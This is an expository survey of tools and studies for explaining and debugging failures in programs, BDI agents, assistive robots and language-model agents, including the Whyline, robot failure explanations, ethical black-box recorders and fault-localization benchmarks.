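Ordinary debugging tools require the programmer to guess where the fault is. She can set a breakpoint, which pauses the program at a line she chooses, or make the program print a value, but her first guess is usually wrong. *Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) describes a tool that starts from what she saw on the screen.

A study participant, referred to as Ellen, was writing a Pac-Man game in which Pac should shrink when a ghost catches him. When the ghost touched Pac, he stayed the same size. Ellen pressed a "why" button, chose a question about why Pac had not resized, and got a diagram of the events that had prevented it. Pac had just eaten the big dot, and her code stopped him from shrinking after that. The program was doing what she had written, and without the answer she might have searched for an error that did not exist.

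Ko and Myers compared six debugging situations that came up both with and without the Whyline. People with the tool took about an eighth of the time on average. They also completed 3.2 of the game's six parts in 90 minutes, compared with 2.25 for people without it. However, there were only five people with the tool and four without, the two groups took part in separate studies, and the researchers improved the tool between sessions.

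A version of the Whyline for the programming language Java had a better test. In *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*, Ko and Myers (2009) gave 20 master's students in software engineering two real bugs from a program of 150,000 lines, with 30 minutes for each bug. Half the students used the Whyline, and half used breakpoints in an otherwise identical interface. All ten Whyline users solved the first bug, compared with three of the breakpoint users, and the Whyline users took about half as long. Four Whyline users solved the second bug, and no breakpoint users did.

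In the second bug, a list omitted any class that had the same name as another. Participants who found the responsible code still took a long time to understand what was wrong with it. Ko and Myers conclude that the Whyline helps people find faulty code but not understand why it is faulty, because the tool has no information about what the program is supposed to do. A record of events has the same limit, since a person still has to judge which event should not have happened.

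### Tracing one wrong action in an agent program

In *Debugging Agent Programs with "Why?" Questions*, Winikoff (2017) adapted this approach to BDI agents and defined an action's explanation as an earlier point where the agent could have gone another way and avoided the action. Because most actions have many such points, the software gives the nearest ones and lets the programmer ask "why?" again about any part of the answer.

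When a programmer asks why an agent performed a step in a plan, the answer combines four facts:

- The agent had the goal that the plan serves.
- The plan's condition was true at that moment.
- Every plan listed before it either did not apply or had already failed.
- Every earlier step in the plan succeeded.

Different questions expose different faults. Asking why a goal failed can show that the agent had no suitable plan. If the agent acted on a false belief, asking about that belief leads back to the step that produced it.

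Winikoff's worked example uses a one-player version of a block-delivery game like the one Harbers and colleagues used to study teamwork. The agent has to deliver a red block, a yellow one and a blue one, and can hold only one at a time. It delivers the first two and picks up a blue block. Then it goes to another room, tries to pick up a second blue block, and fails because its hands are full. The programmer asks four questions:

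| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did you try to pick up the second block? | I had to make a delivery, the next colour was blue, that block was blue, and I was not holding it |
| Why didn't you go to the delivery area instead? | I did, later in the run |
| Why did you believe the conditions for fetching the second block? | They became true when I put down the yellow block |
| Why did you believe you were not holding the second block? | That has been true since the start |

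The last answer seems odd, because the agent has picked up several blocks since the start. The programmer checks the condition and finds that the plan requires that the agent is not holding *this* block, when it should require that the agent is not holding *any* block. This single condition let the wrong plan go first. All the agent's relevant beliefs were true, and it had a suitable plan for delivering the first blue block, which it used a moment later.

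The software reduced a run of 19 events to one condition worth checking, though it did not identify the fault itself. With an ordinary debugger, the programmer would have had to work backwards through the agent's beliefs by hand. Winikoff implemented the questions but did not test them with programmers. He expected them to bring large benefits because the Whyline had done so.

*Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* describes a debugger that records an agent's run so that developers can step backwards through it. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker found that agent programmers preferred a debugger that follows the source code to one that only steps through the agent's decision cycle. In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019) extended this debugging work to the end users of robots.

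### Which explanations help people fix a robot

When a robot stops in a kitchen, the nearest person is rarely a programmer. But if she knows what went wrong, she may be able to fix it, for example by moving an object within the robot's reach. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested what an explanation for such a person should contain.

They simulated a robot that carries objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter and can fail for six reasons. The analysis covered 70 people, after the researchers excluded ten who made no mistakes in the first stage. Everyone first diagnosed six failures without help. They then diagnosed 12 more, with one of four kinds of explanation or none. For each failure, they chose a cause and a solution. If another object was hiding the one the robot wanted, the explanations were roughly as follows:

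| Kind of explanation | What people read |
|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object |
| Action and context | It could not find the object because something hides it from view |
| Action and history | It finished scanning the objects here but could not find the right one |
| Action, context and history | It finished scanning but could not find the object, which is hidden from view |

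People identified the cause better when given explanations with context than when given no explanation (p = 0.001) or explanations without context (p = 0.014). This is a fairly easy test, because an explanation with context nearly states the cause.

It matters more whether explanations help people choose the right fix, but the evidence for this is weaker. Context (p = 0.007) and history (p = 0.006) each improved people's choices compared with no explanation, but the overall tests for the two factors were not significant. For failures inside the robot, which people can't see by looking at the scene, people chose better fixes with the fullest explanation than with none (p = 0.044). For visible failures, no kind of explanation made a significant difference. Each group had only 13 to 15 people, so the study could have missed moderate effects.

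Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write the fullest kind of explanation from the robot's state. They trained it on simulated kitchens, and its explanations matched the correct wording about 82% of the time in an office it had never seen. In a second study with 41 people, participants identified causes much better with explanations from the best version of the network than with no explanation (p < 0.001). The evidence that these explanations helped them choose a fix was weaker (p = 0.060). The network's explanations did not differ significantly from hand-written ones, but the groups were too small to show that the two are equally good.

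A wrong explanation from the network can waste a helper's effort. The network had trouble distinguishing an object that was too far away from one that was too close to other objects. If the object is too close to others but the helper believes it is too far away, they will push it closer to the robot, perhaps along with its neighbours, and the robot will fail again.

### What the helper already knows

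A correct explanation can also fail because the helper doesn't understand it. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), 62 people wrote a robot's requests for help, and other people tried to carry them out in a browser game. Only some helpers saw extra information, such as labels on the robot's parts. In one task, helpers had to connect two parts with invented names such as "Vornak". A helper without labels can do little with that name unless the request also describes the part's colour or shape, and these helpers succeeded more often when requests included such descriptions.

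For 321 requests written by people and sent to both kinds of helper, informed helpers succeeded 76.9% of the time and uninformed helpers 60.1%. Three language models then wrote 24 requests for a separate group of 70 helpers, and the success rates were 73.9% for informed helpers and 57.5% for uninformed helpers. The gap was about 16 or 17 percentage points whether people or models wrote the requests.

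Ekpo and colleagues caution that their two studies cannot establish whether humans or models are better at writing requests for uninformed helpers. Across all the trials with human-written requests, these helpers succeeded only 47.9% of the time, less often than with model-written requests, but the models had no advantage when the requests were matched.

### Language models that explain a robot's failures

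A language model can describe a robot's fault in ordinary English without the special training that Das's network needed. However, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations* that such models often have no information about a robot's internal state.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, addressed this by having the model search the robot's own records. Their robot is an arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks why it cannot do something with an object, the software goes through four checks:

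1. It checks whether the robot knows this kind of object at all.
2. It checks whether the action is in fact possible now, in which case it tells the user so.
3. It checks whether the robot has located such an object nearby.
4. It looks for an unmet condition that blocks the action. If it finds none, it concludes that nobody has taught the robot that action.

The researchers tested parts of this system on 40 recorded or staged situations, running each three times. The model correctly explained every case in which the robot had not located an object, and 79% of cases with an unmet condition. Its suggestions for recovering from a failure were right 78% of the time. The model did considerably worse when it had the camera image and a general description of the robot but not the robot's records.

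Many of the errors came from the names in those records. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the model sometimes misinterpreted as a bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised accuracy on unmet conditions to 92%. Engineers who want good explanations may therefore need to name things clearly when they build the robot.

Users can also correct the robot, which the original model reconciliation algorithms did not allow. If the robot explains that the microwave is closed and the user replies that it is open, the software changes the robot's record. This fixes the fault if the robot was wrong, but a mistaken user introduces a new one. Besch and colleagues have not yet tested the system with users, and one of the two judges of its answers was the language model that wrote them.

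### A flight recorder for robots

After an accident, an investigator may need information that nobody thought to ask for at the time. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant parts of the machine's internal state. They argued that investigators will need this record to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and therefore who is responsible.

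Suppose a household robot knocks over its owner. If data from its recorder show that the sensors never detected her, the investigator will examine the sensors. If they detected her and the robot kept going, the fault is more likely to be in its path-planning software. The robot's own explanation could not settle this, because the software that produced it might share the fault. But the recorder helps only if its designers chose to store the relevant data, and continuously recording the owner's home seriously intrudes on her privacy.

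### Diagnosing failures in a language-model agent's run

An agent built on a language model already produces an execution trace, which is something like a flight recording. Feature attribution, a common way to explain a single output, instead scores how much each part of the input contributed to it. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that such methods have limits for agents, whose decisions build on one another over time.

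*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. The researchers first used feature attribution on programs that sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT jobs. When they slightly altered the input to the simpler program, feature attribution ranked words in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings). With a neural network, the correlation was 0.61.

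They then examined 50 runs of an agent that handles airline customer service, such as rebooking flights. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, read the trace of each run without seeing whether it had succeeded, and labelled it for six kinds of problem. One was inconsistent state tracking, or losing track of the facts. An example would be moving a customer to a Wednesday flight and then booking her luggage for Tuesday.

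| Runs | Share |
|---|---|
| Failed runs with inconsistent state tracking | 52.6% |
| Successful runs with inconsistent state tracking | 19.4% |
| Success rate with the problem | 37.5% |
| Success rate without it | 73.5% |

The problem was 2.7 times as common in failed runs, and runs that had it were 49% less likely to succeed. Feature attribution could also rank the six problems by how well they predicted success across all the runs. That ranking does not show what went wrong in a particular run, whereas the labels do because each applies to a single run.

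These figures are suggestive at best. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper gives the totals as 22 and 28. Using the counts that match the percentages, Fisher's exact test gives p of about 0.03, which would not be significant after correction for six kinds of problem. Difficult requests may also have caused both the confusion and the failures. On a second set of 33 web tasks, inconsistent state tracking was no more common in failed runs, but the agent succeeded only twice, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

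Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are partly subjective because a language model produced them. They also did not measure whether GPT-5 could find the step where a run went wrong, the information a developer most needs.

### Finding the faulty step

Two benchmarks from 2025 measure how well models find faults in agents' runs by comparing the models' answers with human annotations. Who&When contains failed runs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. For each run, annotators identified the agent responsible and the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. TRAIL contains 148 long traces in which annotators marked each error's type and location. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

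Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. But they show that finding a faulty step is much harder than noticing a failure. An early mistake can look harmless until a later step depends on it, much as the block-delivery agent's faulty condition caused no trouble until two blue blocks were available.

Developers can also search for the faulty step themselves. AGDebugger, which Will Epperson and colleagues presented in 2025, displays the messages among a team of agents and lets a developer go back to an earlier one, edit it and rerun the team from there. In interviews beforehand, five expert developers had found it hard to locate errors in long agent conversations and wanted more interactive tools. In a study with 14 participants, rewinding and editing messages proved important for debugging.

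Rewinding lets a developer test a guess about why an agent failed. If she suspects that vague instructions were the cause, she can make them more specific and see whether the run now succeeds. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so one success is weak evidence, and she may need to run both versions several times.

### Why debugging needs faithful explanations, and what they can do to trust

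A developer who believes an unfaithful explanation will change the wrong thing, as in the example of Gemma's number range. Winikoff's answers avoid this problem because they come from the agent's record. A developer should treat a language model's account of its own mistake as a hypothesis to test.

Faithful explanations can reduce trust, as Huang and colleagues found when people saw a Pong-playing program make a wrong move at a critical moment. A company that judges explanations by how much they raise trust therefore has a reason to leave out the faults its engineers most need to see.

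In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) found that people trusted a robot more, thought it more intelligent and found its explanations easier to understand when it explained failures proactively instead of reactively. The comparison does not show whether people trusted either robot more than they would have trusted one that hid its failures.

Winfield and Jirotka argued that robots are unlikely to win the public's trust without the transparency that a black-box recorder provides. Their argument concerns whole industries over many years, whereas Huang's participants judged one program after a few examples. A manufacturer that discloses a fault could lose some customers' trust at first and still gain from it later, if the disclosure leads someone to fix the fault before it injures anyone.
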